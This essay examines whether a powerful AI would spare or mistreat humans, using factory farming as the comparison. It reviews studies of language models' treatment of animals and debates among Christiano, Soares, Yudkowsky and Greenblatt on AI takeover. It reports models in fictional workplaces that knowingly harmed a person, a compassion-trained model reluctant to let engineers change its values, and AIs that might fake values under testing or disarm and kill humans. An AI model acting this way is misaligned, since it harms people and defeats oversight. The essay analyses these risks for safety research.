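Concern without feeling might be safer in one respect. The learner in the example looks away because it finds suffering unpleasant. An agent that counted a person's suffering as a loss, whether or not the agent knew about it, would gain nothing by looking away, since the person would still be suffering. It might decide that some other aim was worth the loss, but it would have no motive to deceive itself about the size of the loss. Such an agent would be difficult to build because developers can reward a system only for what they can measure, so it may learn to care about the measurements instead of the people.

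### How language models treat animals

Researchers cannot yet observe an AI that has humans in its power, but they can test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from huge amounts of human writing before developers train them to be helpful. Several tests of these models concern animals.

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents. In each of 13 scenarios, a customer asked enthusiastically for an experience in a city or region and didn't mention animal welfare. The model searched a list of six to eight options and bought tickets. In Seville, for example, it could choose a bullfight or a flamenco show. The researchers varied the prices, ratings and order of the options, and each model made 156 choices.

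An agent choosing at random would have avoided harmful options 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, did so 64.7% of the time, and the other nine did so between 19% and 40% of the time. When the researchers told the models that they worked for a travel company that favoured experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved, scores rose by an average of 48 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%, but GPT-4.1, an older model, reached only 54%.

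The low scores are less bad than they look, because the researchers deliberately wrote the harmful options to match the customers' requests most closely. A model that considered only those requests would therefore score below chance. Human travel agents might too, but the researchers have not yet tested any. The higher scores are also ambiguous, because models may have avoided the bullfight to please the company rather than to spare the bull.

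Still, most of the models could evidently tell which options harmed animals, and by default this made little difference to what they bought. People who say they care about animals behave similarly on holiday and in supermarkets, though perhaps for different reasons. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the models were trying to avoid an unpleasant thought. They may have treated animal welfare as irrelevant until someone mentioned it.

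The models' choices also followed public opinion. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2%. They did better on activities where animal welfare made up more of the public discussion (a rank correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios). The sample is small, but one would expect this pattern if models learn from human writing which practices people object to.

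*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) found similar signs of borrowed opinions in models' responses. The researchers showed 17 models 1,003 statements that discriminate against animals because of their species, such as one praising a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur 49% of the time and for meat only 28%. Newer and more capable models were not consistently more critical. When asked for longer pieces of writing, models often justified harm to farmed animals but refused to justify harm to other animals. Thilo Hagendorff, Peter Singer and others had documented this kind of bias in earlier language models.

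Models don't eat meat, so they can't be excusing it to justify their own diet, as people do. They probably learned the excuse from human writing. That writing also values people far above pigs, which weakens the case for thinking that models would treat humans the way they treat pigs. In dilemmas about sinking boats, the models in the study were even more likely than people to save one human rather than several animals.

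The models' reasons may be less reassuring. When the researchers described a human and an animal as having equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference between them, but they tended to favour the animal when it was described as more capable. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models give weight to mental capacity rather than to species. A superintelligent AI that followed this principle would put itself and other AIs above humans. The evidence that models follow it is weak, though, because it comes from survey answers, and the surveys may have been in the models' training data.

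### Whether training in compassion for animals helps people

Sutskever's proposal to build an AI that cares about all sentient life assumes that such care would cover humans. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), two researchers at a small group called Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, ran an experiment that bears on this assumption. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, they trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 2,700 artificial documents. These were reports, memos and articles that presented attention to animal welfare as part of making good decisions. Many also said that AI assistants naturally develop empathy for other species. None mentioned humans. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the model on documents about urban density, produced in the same way.

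The model trained on documents about animals scored 55.7% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, against 44.8% for the other copy. It also did better on a test of compassion toward humans. If the choice of documents made no difference, a gap as large as the one on the human test would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (*p* = 0.007). This advantage remained after some further training on unrelated material (*p* = 0.009).

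In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) describe the 11-point gain as an increase in compassion toward humans. Their paper, however, reports both scores behind that figure as results of the animal test and doesn't give the size of the gain on the human test. The statistical result therefore suggests that compassion spread to humans but doesn't show by how much.

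Even that is open to doubt because of the study's design. The human test had about 15 questions, and the researchers list only five of them as concerning compassion for people. Others concerned matters such as seeking power. The models often gave garbled answers. The researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for the chance that some would look significant by luck. They also created the training documents and both tests, and their summary asks for funding to continue the work, so an independent replication would be very useful.

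Another problem is that a different language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both graded the answers to the animal test and wrote most of the training documents. Scores were 8 to 9 points lower when other models wrote the documents. The researchers suggest that Gemini writes better training material, but it may also give higher marks to answers that resemble its own writing. Nobody has yet checked its marks against those of human experts.

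The effect on the model's compassion for animals also faded with more training. At first, the model trained on the researchers' documents scored 76.8%, while one trained on questions and compassionate answers about animals scored 40.4%. After 2,500 examples of ordinary training, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, which is not a significant difference. Companies train their models on far more than 5,000 examples, so compassion that developers add early on might not last until release.

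Compassion may also have made the model less willing to defer to people. On the human test, it was more reluctant to let its engineers change its values and deferred less to users. This fits Byrnes's warning that caring about how people feel can conflict with respecting what they want. But on a standard benchmark of willingness to accept correction, the compassionate model scored almost the same as one without the training (0.367 and 0.365), so the conflict may not be real.

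### Training models to treat others like themselves

Marc Carauleanu, whose views on empathy Byrnes groups with Millidge's, has worked on a more direct method called self-other overlap. Developers compare a model's internal activity when it processes a statement about itself with its activity for a matching statement about someone else, then train the model to make the two more alike. They hope that a model that represents others much as it represents itself will be less likely to deceive or harm them.

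This deliberately produces the overlap that Millidge expects to arise naturally, and it faces the same objection from Byrnes. A useful assistant has to know that its user is hungry and that it isn't, so further training for usefulness could separate its representations of itself and the user again. Even if they stayed close, the model would treat people well only to the extent that it treated itself well, and it is unclear what treating itself well means for a language model. Less deception would be valuable, but an AI can be completely honest with people and still do very little for them.

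### Recognizing a harm to people and causing it anyway

In the tests closest to the argument, the possible victims are humans. Researchers put language models in fictional workplaces where a person stood in the way of the model's goal. Some models wrote in their reasoning that a harmful act would be wrong, and then carried it out.

That clearly shows moral knowledge failing to control behaviour, but it doesn't quite show empathy failing to do so, because a model can recognize that an act is wrong without being moved by the victim's suffering. The scenarios were also artificial and often left the model few other ways to reach its goal, so they provide little evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

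Brazilek and Tidmarsh give a reason not to rely on what models say in conversation. They cite research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which standard safety training made a model behave well in chat while it continued to misbehave when carrying out tasks. Similarly, a model that answers questions about compassion well may still book a bullfight when carrying out a task.

### What tests can show about a much stronger AI

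A test of compassion is most informative when the model can't tell what the testers want. Brazilek and colleagues had another model read 3,120 transcripts for signs that their AI travel agents knew they were being tested, and it found none. But they used only one rather small model, which could find only signs that the travel agents had put into words. They also think that sufficiently capable models probably do recognize some of the time that the list of options is artificial.

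This becomes a serious problem with a more capable AI. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that an AI that shared human values and one that pretended to would behave identically in training, so training could not correct the pretence.

A test of whether an AI cares about people can lose much of its value if an uncaring AI recognizes the test. Suppose testers think there is an even chance that an AI cares, and that a caring AI passes 95% of the time. If an uncaring AI passes only 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the AI cares from 50% to about 83%. If an uncaring AI does recognize the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to about 51%. A failure would still be informative, since an AI would seldom have a reason to seem less caring than it is.

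Testers also can't reproduce the difference in power between farmers and hens. They can retrain or switch off any model they test today, and an AI that depends on people's goodwill may treat them well for that reason alone. Its behavior in tests is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat people who couldn't retrain it or switch it off.

Researchers may learn more by looking inside the system. Millidge proposes showing an AI examples of other beings' experiences during training and measuring how its reward model responds to each, which would show whom its empathy covered and how strongly. Brazilek and colleagues want to examine the internal activity of models whose inner workings are public, to distinguish concern for animals from obedience to a prompt. An AI might find it harder to fake its internal activity than its answers. But researchers would first have to work out what concern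 for humans looks like inside an AI, and so far they have mostly had to judge that concern by what the AI says and does.

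## Whether slight kindness would be enough to spare humans

An AI wouldn't need to care much about humans to spare them if doing so took almost none of its resources. Slight kindness means being willing to devote a very small share of one's resources to what existing weaker beings want. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks powerful AIs may well have it, because humans do. In 2023 he argued about this online with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies rush to build it. Both used how people treat animals as evidence.

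### What sparing humans would cost an AI

Commenting on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing everyone would give an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Sparing people would set an AI back mainly by delaying it. An AI that built factories as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat and kill a great many people as a side effect. Christiano thinks that keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year.

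The longer an AI waits, the fewer galaxies it can reach, because the expansion of the universe carries distant ones away. If the number within reach fell steadily to zero over ten billion years, waiting a year would lose the AI one in ten billion of those galaxies, and waiting a month about one in 120 billion.

Ryan Greenblatt gives similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's long-run resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while its factories ruined the planet would take less. Keeping only "uploads", digital copies of people's brains, might use about a trillionth. These are guesses about technology that doesn't exist, and they assume a patient AI. If it cared much more about this month than the next, even a short delay to spare humans would be a large sacrifice.

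Christiano estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He says people would spend far more than that on many goals, such as preserving the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. That seems right, and an AI would have to be much less generous than humanity to refuse to spend the same share of its resources on sparing humans.

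### Why a low price is not enough

MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), argues that having plenty of room in the solar system won't keep humans safe. A superintelligent AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap for it would reduce the energy the AI collects by that fraction. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. People could trade for the sunlight only if they could offer something that the AI couldn't get elsewhere using fewer resources.

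Yudkowsky explains that he is making only the very narrow claim that Arnault's wealth lets him easily spend $77 on a cookie but gives him no reason to want one. This refutes anyone who argues that an AI would spare humans simply because doing so would use few of its resources. It doesn't contradict Christiano, who assumes that the AI has some small wish to spare them.

Soares makes a similar point about horses. Their numbers fell sharply after cars replaced them, and many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around.

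Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault gave $77 each to random causes, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, so any particular cause would almost certainly get nothing. But humans would not be a random cause to an AI, because they would have built it, trained it on their writing and dealt with it every day. Christiano thinks this gives an AI many ways to end up caring about them a little, though he admits it might come to dislike them instead.

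### What people spend on weaker beings

Christiano believes that people collectively give well over a millionth of their resources to protecting what weaker beings want. Spending on farmed animals alone seems to support this, since the roughly $400 million spent on reducing the harm from factory farming is about four millionths of what the world economy produces in a year.

He also says that people kill cows because doing so meaningfully serves some other goal, and that they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily insignificant reason. Factory farming shows how small a gain can count as meaningful. Many shoppers won't pay an extra $12.50 a year to keep a hen out of a cage, and about a euro would give a meat chicken more space and a less painful body. His remark is still true, since these savings are worth something to the people who make them. But it implies that animals are safe only when people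 gain practically nothing by harming them, and an AI with a use for every planet would gain something from the Earth.

The amounts support Christiano's view. If every land animal killed for food were a chicken and each needed that extra euro, the total would be about €88 billion a year, or roughly a thousandth of world output, which people have declined to pay. Christiano estimates that sparing humans would take at most a billionth of the AI's resources, a share a million times smaller. If the AI used four millionths of its resources to spare humans, the same share that people spend on reducing the harm from factory farming, it would be using 4,000 times what is needed.

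Someone who wants to use factory farming against Christiano therefore has to explain why an AI would not use the few resources needed to spare humans. One possible reason is neglect. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations almost never do well at pursuing goals that need few resources but are unrelated to anything else they are doing, because arranging anything takes effort. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at this, and considers it plausible but unlikely that an AI would want to spare humans and never get around to it.

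Another reason is that Christiano's figure is an average across humanity, which a generous minority can raise, as a few high bidders did in Lusk and Norwood's hen auction. If a single AI, or many copies of one, gained all the power, humans would depend on that AI's preferences alone. Christiano would answer that individual people also have a great variety of small preferences, so an AI with a similar variety would probably have a little kindness among them.

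People have also often shown no kindness to other people. Critics of Christiano point out that millions of ordinary people have gone along with genocide, and that kindness depends heavily on whom people count as part of their group. An AI that learned from humans could learn to limit its kindness in the same way. But the killers in a genocide usually see the victims as enemies or want what they have, so these cases don't show people refusing to spare others when it would take almost no sacrifice. They suggest that an AI's kindness would be least reliable if it came to see humans as opponents, which it might well do while taking power from them.

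### Whether an AI would have even slight kindness

Christiano understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would be unwilling to spend even a trillionth of its resources on weaker beings. A trillionth is a million times less than the share he thinks humans spend. He argues that such confidence needs a special explanation of why AIs would be different, since humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

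Human kindness may be an accident. Evolution made people care for babies and relatives, and the feeling spilled over to strangers and animals. Christiano replies that AI training could also produce kindness by accident. Developers train AIs to imitate humans, who are known to be kind, and reward them for behaving kindly. This seems at least as likely to produce real kindness as anything evolution did.

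Yudkowsky has a longer list of accidents that made humans kinder. For example, early humans traded favours, lived among allies and used empathy to predict one another. Christiano thinks a long list weakens the case that humans are a rare exception. If ten separate things each made humans a little kinder, kindness must have many possible sources, and other minds would probably have some of them. The case would be stronger if human kindness came from a single unusual cause.

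He also considers whether people might expect kindness in AIs just because they happen to have it themselves, like a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. He accepts that expecting AIs to care about art would be this kind of mistake, since humans have no reason to ask about art except that they like it. But any species that built a powerful AI, kind or not, would want to know whether the AI would spare it.

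He is most persuaded by the argument that evolution shaped human kindness before people were very intelligent, while developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. Training could therefore remove kindness that evolution did not remove. He thinks this would happen only if kindness made the AI do worse in training. That is a real possibility when developers reward an AI for making money or defeating competitors, but companies also have reasons to penalize unkindness to customers.

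Christiano thinks these arguments could lower the chance of slight kindness to about 50% or somewhat less, but not close to zero. He can't claim much more than that from a sample of one species.

Soares responds that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem. He argues that the hard part is aiming the care at the right thing and making it last as the AI grows more capable and reconsiders its values. If developers could do that, giving humans more weight would be comparatively easy. He and Yudkowsky develop this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish an AI with some human-like values from one that has all human values but gives them little weight. For example, an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might make people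 relive the same excellent day forever.

Greenblatt has become less confident that AIs would care about humans for their own sake. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he gives about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gives about a 75% chance that some kind of trade would give them reason to do so, provided that they cared about such trades and nobody offered more for a different outcome. Much of his hope for human survival therefore depends on the kindness of others, such as aliens who might reward an AI for keeping its makers alive.

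### Why a small preference may not get a small share

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a slight share of one's resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will buy only peaches, unless she wants variety, rather than spend 1% of her fruit budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a universe with humans to one without them, other things being equal, but prefer gaining one more galaxy to keeping the humans. The same problem arises with an agent whose aim is linear in resources, because a small share of a huge fortune is still a huge amount to it.

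Greenblatt replied that by slight kindness he meant a willingness to give up the share, so an AI with only a weak preference for humans wouldn't qualify. He thinks this stronger kindness is natural, because people often have it. Even people who try to do as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

That example shows people refusing to harm other people, though. Caviola found that people are less reluctant to harm pigs for some benefit. An AI that treated killing humans as forbidden would spare them even if a galaxy were at stake, but one that treated humans as people treat pigs might count the galaxy as the larger gain. Factory farming is therefore evidence against relying on the kind of concern people have for farmed animals, even if sparing humans would take only a tiny share of the AI's resources.

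### Kindness that goes wrong

Soares accepts that existing humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on giving them what they want in precisely the right way, but he doubts it would choose that way. For example, it might grant people's wishes, and only very careful people would avoid ruining themselves. With a baby, the AI would have to decide whether satisfying the baby's preferences meant letting the baby grow up. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematode worms as people and build a paradise mainly for them.

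Christiano thinks this makes ordinary kindness sound much harder than it is. When people see that someone hates the help they are giving, they usually stop and try something else. They don't need a complete theory of what that person would want after ideal reflection. Respecting the person's own choices is enough to rule out killing them. He imagines aliens who wonder whether humans will murder them all and conclude that humans may let them get on with their lives, since humans have no reason to kill them.

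Soares worries more about help that people welcome. They could agree to every step and end up in a situation they would have rejected at the start, much as a teenager able to bind himself permanently might commit to a foolish philosophy. A cautious helper could avoid this by not giving people new powers, but only if it cared how they ended up.

The exchange led Soares to think it somewhat more plausible that an AI would keep existing humans alive and warp them in a direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He remained sceptical that it would do right by them.

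Another participant thought that kindness towards existing beings might not survive an AI's reflection on its own values. He compared this to someone in a pre-modern society who learns that people in the future will do nothing for the gods in the sky. The future people aren't being cruel, since they no longer believe the gods exist. An AI might similarly decide that "what humans want" was too confused an idea to guide it. Others replied that an AI with any kindness would avoid changing its values in ways it expected to be horrifying. That would help if the AI could foresee the result, but changes that each seemed reasonable could still add up to values it wouldn't have chosen.

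### Care that remakes its object

Caring about a creature often makes people want to change it to suit their own preferences, rather than give it what it wants. Soares says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into beings that understood friendship.

Conservation could also change what it preserves. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people with enough power would edit nature as well as preserve it, getting rid of mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony. Many people would consider that an improvement, and so might most animals. But people would be changing nature to suit human tastes, and an AI that preserved humans would probably make changes to suit its own.

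People love dogs, but they also created them, turning wolves into dogs over thousands of years by breeding them for hunting, guarding, herding and companionship. *Are we the Wolves now?* (2025) suggests that a dominant AI might do something similar to humans, making them more useful or more predictable instead of wiping them out. Meat chickens have painful bodies because people want cheap meat, but affection can also do damage without any practical purpose. Bartlett's French bulldog, which he mentioned to Hinton, belongs to a breed with a flat face that many owners find charming, and many of these dogs have trouble breathing because of it.

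Soares fears that humans would end up as a "facsimile" of humanity, adjusted until the AI liked it better than the original. He doesn't count that as survival. Greenblatt partly agrees, since he counts it as death if an AI changes someone into an extremely different person without informed consent.

The comparison with dogs has limits because humans, unlike wolves, could object to how they were being changed. An AI that cared about what people wanted would have to take their objections seriously. But breeding changed the wolves' descendants, not the wolves themselves, and slight kindness, as Christiano defines it, covers only beings that already exist. It would protect later generations only to the extent that people alive now cared what happened to them, and an AI could change those generations slowly enough that nobody saw much to object to.

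### Why conflict between AIs could matter more than cost

In his comment on Soares's post, Christiano judged conflict between powerful AIs, rather than indifference, to be the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Delaying a few days to spare humans would make almost no difference to AIs as a group, but it could cause one of them to lose a war.

Suppose two AIs of equal size each double their industry every month and will eventually divide the reachable galaxies in proportion to their size. One of them pauses for a month to move people into shelters. Its rival is then twice as large, so the one that paused gets a third of the galaxies instead of half, a loss of a third of its share. If both had paused, each would still have had half, and the delay would have reduced the total by only about one part in 120 billion.

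The AI that pauses alone is like an egg company that gives up cages while its competitors keep theirs. Slight kindness would make both AIs accept a joint pause, but neither would pause alone unless it valued humans at a third of everything it hoped to gain. Greenblatt also says slight kindness fails in an industrial race among AIs that can't coordinate. More capable AIs might be better than egg companies at making binding agreements, so the danger is greatest if the race begins before they can make them.

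Competition could also remove the kindness itself. AIs will probably help to build other AIs, and the AIs that seize resources fastest would end up controlling most of those resources. A small preference for sparing humans would put an AI at a disadvantage whenever it slowed the AI down. A very patient AI could avoid this by acting like its most ruthless rivals until it was secure and being kind afterwards, but humans might not survive until then.

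Soares expects fewer drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, competition would be less of a threat to humans, but what happened to them would depend entirely on that AI's values.

Humans could also be in danger before any AI had secured its position. Christiano thinks a relatively weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, or kill them because it couldn't otherwise be sure of controlling them. Soares thinks even a strong AI would have a reason to kill people, because those who had built one superintelligent AI might build a rival. Christiano replies that a very powerful AI could guard against this with much less than a trillionth of its resources. People would also probably attack an AI's factories if the factories began to make the Earth uninhabitable, and an AI with only slight kindness might then find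 it easier to kill people than to go on protecting them.

Greenblatt includes such dangers in his estimate of what would happen if AIs took over against their developers' intentions. He expects about half of all people to die, with a 25% chance that nobody survives. Christiano also argued for slight kindness while giving a roughly 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions. So someone can believe that AIs will probably be slightly kind and still think a takeover would be extremely dangerous.

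### Survival, welfare and control

Factory farms keep tens of billions of animals alive at any one time, so an AI that kept humans alive would not necessarily treat them well. Farmers keep animals for what they produce. An AI with slight kindness would have a different motive, but it could still leave people with very little. Greenblatt notes that it might boil the oceans and destroy nearly all other life while keeping humans in a shelter.

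A reader of the notes on Redwood Research's site gives a numerical example. Suppose an AI counts each human death as a loss of 1, values humans' use of a star at 10, and values its own use of that star at 1,000. Killing eight billion people would count as a loss of 8 billion, so the AI would give up a great many stars to avoid it. But it would never give humans a star they didn't need to stay alive, because it would lose 1,000 and gain only 10. The reader puts the chance of an AI caring even this much at about 1%.

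A lack of resources wouldn't force an AI to treat humans so badly. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes supposes that one galaxy is about a billionth of what an AI could reach. If so, a trillionth of what it could reach is a thousandth of a galaxy, or around a hundred million stars. Greenblatt thinks a patient AI would lose far less by giving humans a whole star in the long run than by accepting the initial delay needed to keep them alive. So how well people lived would depend mainly on what the AI wanted for them.

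An AI might care a great deal about people's happiness and still be unwilling to let them control their own future. A well-loved dog lives comfortably, but its owner decides where it lives, whether it breeds and when a vet will put it down. An AI could look after people in the same way, and might be better than they are at predicting what would make them happy. To leave them in control of even a small part of the universe, it would have to let them make choices it thought were bad.

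In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that an AI might keep humans alive, but they consider it overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone. They think that most outcomes in which people survived would also be catastrophes. They would regard it as a tragedy on a cosmic scale if humanity lived happily in a "terrarium" while an AI used the rest of the universe for something worthless. Most people probably care more about whether they and their families live than about distant galaxies, so they might find the terrarium much better than extinction. Christiano gives survival a far better chance, but he also thinks that letting AIs take over would be an irreversible decision, and probably a mistake even if it didn't kill billions of people.

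## Where the comparison breaks down

An AI with humans in its power would differ from a farmer with chickens in at least seven ways. Some of these differences would make humans safer than chickens, others would put them in more danger, and a few could do either.

### Humans have little that an AI would want

Farmed chickens suffer because their bodies are the product. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a superintelligent AI with mature technology would have no comparable use for humans, because it could build machines that did any job better than a person. It would therefore gain nothing by keeping people in bad conditions for what they produced.

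This makes a human version of the factory farm very unlikely in the long run. The risk is greater early on. An AI that took control before it had enough robots to run power stations and chip factories would still need human workers, and it might treat them harshly to get more work out of them.

Farmers keep chickens alive only because chickens are useful, and horses show what can happen to animals that stop being useful. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. By 1960, after engines had taken over their work, about three million remained. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* explains that an additional horse was no longer worth its feed and care.

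Many Americans were still fond of horses, but that didn't prevent the horse population from declining. The decline didn't require much cruelty either, because a horse lives for about 25 years, and over half a century owners could have achieved most of it just by breeding fewer. An AI could let the human population shrink in the same way, and slight kindness might not stop it, since that kindness covers only beings that already exist.

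Affection did help horses later. A reader quoted in Marginal Revolution's *From the comments* (2013) says the American horse population recovered because people keep horses as pets, and puts it at about nine million, roughly a third of its peak.

Some economists think the comparison with horses is wrong. Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) points out that demand for human labour would vanish only if every dollar went to products that no human had helped to make, deliver or sell. If AI took over 85% of the economy, and human labour made up at least 30% of the value of the remaining 15%, in things like elder care and live performance, workers would still receive at least 4.5% of all spending. People also seem to value what other people make. In one experiment, human-made artwork gained 44% in value when buyers knew nobody else could have it, while AI-made artwork gained 21%.

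This is a good argument about unemployment, but it depends on people still doing the spending. If an AI controlled the resources, there would be a market for human nurses and musicians only if the AI wanted one or left people enough money to hire each other.

Being useless to an AI would protect humans from being farmed but not from being displaced. A caged hen's life may be so bad that she would lose nothing if farmers stopped breeding hens. Most people value their lives and would see displacement as a loss.

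### People choose what an AI learns to care about

Nobody designed humans to care about chickens, but developers choose an AI's training material and rewards, so they could try to train it to care directly about humans. If they succeeded, the way people treat chickens would be very weak evidence of how the AI would treat people.

This difference could make humans safer than any other could, but only if developers can set the aim reliably. Yudkowsky denies that they can. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he says that an AI that cared about humanity could easily find the resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone, and far more sunlight than that reaches the Earth. But he thinks nobody can produce this care with current machine learning.

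Parental care shows that strong and fairly dependable care for a helpless party is at least possible. But parental care evolved under conditions where parents actually had babies in their power, and those who neglected their babies left fewer descendants. To test a superintelligent AI under similar conditions, developers would first have to put humans in its power, and they might not get a second attempt.

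Without that test, developers could easily mistake behaviour that comes from an AI's dependence on their goodwill for concern. Including characters in its training who are too weak ever to return a favour might help, but the AI could also learn to be kind to them because its developers, who are not weak, reward it for doing so.

### Humans can speak and bargain

People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans sometimes say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Katja Grace (2023) replies that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, chasing other insects off crops or checking for leaks inside walls. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, so $5 worth of sugar might be enough to hire it. In return, the colony could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while human cleaners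 charge around $35 an hour.

In her view, people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Even a very simple deal, in which the ants left the house and the owner didn't kill them, would benefit both sides. An AI could make a deal like that with humans. If it wanted a piece of land, it could offer the people living there something in return for moving.

Grace accepts that humans may eventually be less useful to an AI than ants could be to us, because ants can do things we can't. Economists would reply that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, which they call comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both faster. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia trades 30 extra buns for 15 hot dogs,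 it needs 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

He objects that this calculation assumes both countries will go on existing. Suppose an AI values a town's yearly output at 60 and can buy it for 50. It gains 10 a year by trading with the town instead of ignoring it. But if it could gain 1,000 a year by covering the site with its own machines, trade alone would not give it enough reason to keep the town. It would also have to value the townspeople's welfare at more than 990 a year.

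In *Of Justice* (1751), David Hume considered what people would owe to creatures that were rational but far too weak to resist them. He thought people should treat such creatures gently, but the rules of justice would not apply. The creatures would own nothing securely, and human "compassion and kindness" would be their only protection. He said this was plainly the position of animals.

Hume also wrote that when Europeans believed they were that far above Native Americans, they gave up "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". Being able to speak, object and trade didn't protect Native Americans. Hume thought that women in many countries had escaped a similar subjection by dividing the men who held power over them. Humans might try to divide rival AIs in the same way, if there were any and at least one of them had a use for human help.

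Brynjolfsson and McAfee also point out that humans, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. These abilities protect people while human institutions still work, and people could use them to avoid ending up in an AI's power. Once people were in its power, they would keep their property only as long as the AI respected it. The ability to revolt could even make humans less safe, because an AI might want to disarm people who could fight back, whereas a farmer has no reason to fear a hen.

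An AI might have a selfish reason to be kind to humans even if they had nothing to trade. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests an AI might treat humans well in the hope that a more powerful successor would treat it well in turn. People could already reason the same way and treat animals well in the hope that AI will treat people well, but few seem to have given up meat for that reason.

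Being able to speak helps a weaker party most when the stronger party already cares a little and needs to know what the weaker one wants. To find out how much a pig values company, researchers had to count how often it would press a lever. An AI could ask people what they value, and they could tell it when its help was making things worse.

### Whether humans would count as persons

Many people believe it is acceptable to kill a pig for food but not to kill a person, no matter how much others would benefit. If humans have a special moral status that pigs lack, and an AI recognized it, humans might not need the AI's empathy.

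The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that all persons have the same moral status, a view that Agar (2012) describes and criticizes in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*. For Buchanan, a person is any being that can act for reasons and take part in holding itself and others accountable. Reasoning better than this threshold requires does not raise a person's status. On this view, a superintelligent AI would have the same moral status as a human even though it would reason better, just as some humans reason better than others.

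Alternatively, moral status may keep rising with mental capacity. People often appeal to capacity to explain why they matter more than pigs, and an AI could use the same argument to rank itself above people.

The equality of humans doesn't settle which view is right. Agar compares moral status to a language school that places students in beginner, intermediate or advanced classes. Small differences in ability don't change a student's class, but large ones do. Similarly, all humans might have the same moral status because the differences between them are small, while a much more capable being might have a higher status.

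Buchanan asks what the higher class would consist of, since nobody can describe it. Agar replies that we should expect this, because if the class depends on a kind of reasoning that humans can't do, humans can't fully understand it. A being just below a threshold might notice that others like it suffer more often than beings above the threshold, without understanding why.

If killing a person is always wrong, it is also hard to see how any being could have more protection than a person. The philosopher Jeff McMahan answers that killing a person isn't always wrong. He thinks it would be acceptable to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a town. A being could have a higher status than a person if it would be wrong to sacrifice that being even to save a town.

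Agar recommends that we defer to sincere beings with much greater mental powers about whether higher moral statuses exist, as an ordinary student of mathematics defers to a brilliant mathematician. That advice would be risky with an AI because, unlike the mathematician, it would gain a great deal if humans agreed that its interests came first. Humans would also have no way to check its sincerity. Agar also thinks it would be wrong to create beings whose needs took precedence over our own.

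A threshold may not protect humans, either. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues that anyone who bases moral status on respect for persons must give radically enhanced persons a higher status than ordinary ones. Buchanan thinks such beings might be more admirable than we are without having a higher status. I can't be sure which argument an AI would find more convincing, and neither would restrain an AI that didn't care about moral arguments.

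Van Belle lists several principles that a sentient superintelligent AI might hold, including that it would put its own needs above those of less sentient beings, humans among them. He has high confidence in this one, though he says no empirical evidence supports any item on the list. Language models' survey answers are also slight evidence that they weigh mental capacity more than species.

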